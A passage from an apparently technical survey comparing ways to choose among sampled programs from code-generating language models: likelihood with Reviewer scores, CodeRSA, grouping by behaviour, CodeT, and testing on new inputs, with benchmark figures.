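Adding the Reviewer score to the summed likelihood raised Codex's accuracy on HumanEval from 45.1% to 56.7%, and adding it to the average likelihood raised accuracy from 60.2% to 62.5%. The Reviewer score alone reached 61.2%, so combining it with the summed likelihood was worse than using it alone. However, the combined scores ranked all three kinds of planted program low.

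Across eight models and six datasets, the better of the two combined scores beat the better of the two likelihood scores in 43 of 48 cases. All five exceptions involved CodeGen models. For example, the largest CodeGen model fell from 50.3% to 47.4% on the cleaned-up MBPP. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in training left these models less able to predict a description from code.

Later results are weaker. *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) tested adding the Reviewer score to the summed likelihood in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The median gain was about one point, but for Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on an extended version of MBPP, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.6%. In the Verilog experiments by Yang and colleagues, adding the Reviewer score changed the average on the larger benchmark from 35.5% to 35.4%.

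### Comparing candidates through their own descriptions

Cao and colleagues' own method, CodeRSA, extends the idea. It borrows from a theory of conversation in which a listener asks why a speaker chose these words over others. The model first writes a description *d<sub>i</sub>* of what each candidate *y<sub>i</sub>* actually does. CodeRSA then compares every pair of candidates by computing

$$\Delta_{ij} = \bigl[L(x, y_i) - L(d_j, y_i)\bigr] - \bigl[L(x, y_j) - L(d_i, y_j)\bigr]$$

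where *L*(*d*, *y*) is the summed log-likelihood of program *y* given description *d*. Candidate *y<sub>i</sub>* wins if the result is positive. Each bracket compares a program with itself under two descriptions, so much of the effect of its length, names and layout cancels. The final score combines the share of comparisons a candidate wins with its average log-likelihood over all the descriptions, which brings some of those effects back.

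One MBPP task asks for the product of the first even and first odd number in a list. Llama-3-8B wrote a wrong program that just multiplies two numbers passed to it, and gave it a summed log-likelihood of −23.06, against −36.67 for a correct program. The correct program's Reviewer score was 10.7 higher, which was not enough to close the 13.6 gap in log-likelihood. Under CodeRSA, the correct program won all nine of its comparisons and the wrong one won four.

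CodeRSA had the highest average accuracy in 10 of the 12 settings and beat the combined Reviewer score in all 12, although some of the gains were too small to be statistically clear. With ten candidates, it took 3.16 seconds per problem on one GPU, compared with 0.42 for the combined Reviewer score and 0.22 for likelihood alone. The computation grows with the square of the number of candidates.

The comparison could in principle separate A from D if the model's descriptions mention the detail where the programs differ. When Cao and colleagues checked 400 of the descriptions by hand, 70% were accurate, but 24% left out something important or described it vaguely. If the model has memorised D, D's likelihood may also barely depend on the description, and the comparison would then be of little use.

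### Grouping programs by what they do

Another approach is to count how many samples behave in the same way. Shi and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that disagrees least with the others. They ran every candidate on a set of inputs *T* and chose

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{y'} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f_y(t) = f_{y'}(t) \text{ for all } t \in T\bigr]$$

The indicator **1** equals one if two programs give the same outputs and zero otherwise. A program that crashes matches nothing. The method needs program inputs but not the correct outputs for them. On the SQL benchmark Spider, choosing among 25 Codex samples this way gave 63.6% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for a single sample.

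This undoes the splitting of probability between different versions of a program. The expected number of samples that compute a function is the pool size times the total probability of its behaviour class. With the earlier figures, a pool of 100 samples would contain about 45 versions of A and two copies of B. Counted together, the versions of A outnumber the copies of B, even though B has a higher likelihood than any single version of A.

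The inputs have to make the functions produce different outputs. The twenty visible tests would put all four programs in the running example in one group. Shi and colleagues break ties by likelihood, so their method would return B if the tool used the sum. Adding one list without a close pair to the inputs would put A and B in separate groups.

Poor inputs may explain why the method barely beat random choice on HumanEval in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. It chose a correct Codex program 50.5% of the time, against 49.2% for a random choice. On the cleaned-up MBPP, it reached 63.9%, against 58.8%. Zhang and colleagues blame the HumanEval inputs, which they took from the first example in each description.

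*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the model write complete tests, with both inputs and expected outputs. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by the number of programs multiplied by the number of tests passed. In the paper's example of a function that squares a number, two programs that pass three tests score 6 and beat one program that passes four. The method can therefore still choose a correct program when some of the tests are wrong.

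With a Codex model on HumanEval, CodeT raised accuracy from 47.0% for a single sample to 65.8%. Grouping the programs by their outputs alone reached 55.1%. CodeT takes a lot of compute. For its comparison on HumanEval+, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* used up to 500 generated tests per problem.

If running the code is unsafe or impractical, a model can judge whether programs are equivalent. Bouchard and colleagues drew ten extra samples per problem and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether pairs of programs would give the same outputs on all valid inputs. They then sorted the programs into clusters. One of their scores, functional entropy, is

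$$-\sum_{C} P(C) \log P(C)$$

where *P*(*C*) is the share of samples in cluster *C*. It is zero when every program falls into one cluster and rises as the samples spread out.

On LiveCodeBench, scores of this kind had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for averaged likelihood. On Java problems, their AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.70. Like the other AUROC figures, these are only indirect evidence about reranking.

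The judge rarely merged Python programs that behaved differently. In about 96% of the clusters with more than one program, all the programs gave identical outputs when Bouchard and colleagues ran them on the test inputs. But the tests were finite, so a pair like A and D could pass them and still differ on an untested input.

### When samples share a mistake

CodeT assumes that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. This assumption fails for common mistakes, because many samples share them. Suppose 40% of a model's samples are versions of a correct program A, 60% are versions of a wrong program D, and the two give different outputs on the test inputs. A single random sample is correct 40% of the time, but a majority vote picks A only about 15% of the time with 25 samples and 2% with 101.

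Recitation makes this worse. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of the samples were copies of D, so D would have a majority in a pool of 25 samples more than 90% of the time. Bouchard and colleagues note that confidence is at its maximum when all samples fall into one cluster, even if the code is wrong.

A single correct test may not help either. If 40 versions of A pass all 20 generated tests and 60 copies of D pass 19, CodeT scores A's group at 800 and D's at 1,140.

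Real samples often share mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a manual analysis of about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen problems. Even when programs failed different tests, many had the same underlying fault. Models can also repeat a mistake when they describe the task in another form. In an example from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), a task requires at least as many black balls as white ones. A sampled program always chose equal numbers, and a separately generated specification contained the same error.

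Comparing programs on several inputs reduces some accidental agreement between wrong ones. *ExeCRE* (2026) gives an example with seven programs, three correct and four containing one of two bugs. One input triggers both bugs, and all four wrong programs return the same answer, so a majority vote on that input picks the wrong answer. Averaged over three inputs, the correct programs have a higher agreement score than the wrong ones, 13/21 compared with 11/21.

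Averaging agreement also avoids a problem with strict grouping, which can fail to find a majority if valid solutions differ on even one edge case (*Majority Voting for Code Generation*, 2026). But the averaged score hardly separates A from D.

Mixing models helps a little. *X-Coder* (2026) used a vote among four solutions to determine the correct outputs for test inputs from 500 programming tasks. The vote was 89.9% accurate when all four solutions came from one model and 92.6% accurate when two came from each of two models. Doubling the mixed pool to eight solutions raised accuracy only to 92.9%. If both models had learned D from the same benchmark, mixing them would not remove the error.

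### Running programs on new inputs

A more direct check tests the function *f<sub>y</sub>* itself by running the program on an input that played no part in writing or choosing it, then comparing the output with the right answer.

Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *DOCE*, compared several checks on the same pools of 50 programs from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. Some problems came with a few trial tests whose right outputs were known. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

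| Way of choosing | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.2 | 13.3 |
| Averaged likelihood | 38.7 | 16.3 |
| Likelihood and Reviewer score | 40.5 | 15.9 |
| Agreement between outputs | 49.5 | 23.7 |
| Passing the trial tests | 59.7 | 29.6 |
| Trial tests, then agreement | 70.1 | 38.7 |
| Perfect choice | 76.2 | 44.1 |

Checking candidates against a few known answers helped more than any score computed from probabilities. Adding likelihood to the trial tests and agreement raised the HumanEval+ result only from 70.1% to 70.6%, and lowered the LiveCodeBench result to 33.4%. The agreement figures are somewhat optimistic, because Li, Fernandes and colleagues ran the candidates on inputs from the tests later used to grade them. A tool in everyday use would have to find its own inputs.

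It would also need the right outputs. A model can guess them, but the benefit depends on how accurate its guesses are. In Yang and colleagues' Verilog experiments, CodeT averaged 54.7% on the larger benchmark when each model wrote its own tests, barely above the 54.0% for greedy decoding. With tests written by GPT-5, it averaged 59.2%. A model that has memorised the original `has_close_elements` problem might also write the original answer, `False`, for two numbers exactly the threshold apart, and that test would reject A and accept D.

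Some checks test a relation that any correct program should satisfy, so they don't need exact answers. Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, had a model write both ordinary tests and such relations. For `has_close_elements`, reordering the list must not change the answer. C fails this check if the input is one of its listed cases, since the reordered list is not in its table. B passes because its answer never changes, and D passes because its comparison does not depend on order.

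Li, Key and Ellis combined the results of these checks with the size of each behaviour group and the averaged log-likelihood to estimate whether a program was correct. Their system could return no program when the estimate was low. When it avoided all wrong answers on HumanEval, it returned a correct program for only 44.4% of the problems for which it had one, down from 93.4%. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests, so a test-fitting program could still have passed.

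No finite set of inputs proves that a program is general. If a program fails on a fraction *q* of randomly drawn inputs, the chance that *n* of them all miss the fault is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If half of all random lists have no close pair, ten random lists miss B's fault about one time in a thousand. If D fails on one random input in 10,000, a thousand random inputs miss its fault 90% of the time. A single test at the boundary exposes D's fault, but someone has to think of testing there. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This bound gives little information about rare inputs.

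Changing the task, as MaxxBench does, tests the model more than it tests any one program. Each program the model writes for the new task still needs to be checked on new inputs.

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment tested the effect, and "reasoned" means the effect follows from the running example or the calculations above.

| Check | Near-empty and constant programs (B) | Repetition and tables of cases (C) | Recited or familiar wrong programs (D) |
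|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | Remove a bare `return` (measured), may miss B (reasoned) | Remove fifty print lines (measured), may miss C (reasoned) | No effect (reasoned) |
| Likelihood with Reviewer score | Demotes a bare `return` (measured) and B (reasoned) | Demotes fifty print lines (measured) and C (reasoned) | Little effect on a memorised program (reasoned) |
| CodeRSA | Demoted an overly generic program in one example (measured), should demote B (reasoned) | Should demote C (reasoned) | Little effect on a memorised program (reasoned) |
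| Grouping by behaviour | Demotes B if it is rare and the inputs separate it from A (reasoned) | Demotes C under the same conditions (reasoned) | Can favour a shared mistake (measured), including a recited one (reasoned) |
| New inputs with right answers | One list without a close pair exposes B (reasoned) | One unlisted close pair exposes C (reasoned) | Extra tests expose some subtle errors (measured), but D needs a boundary case (reasoned) |
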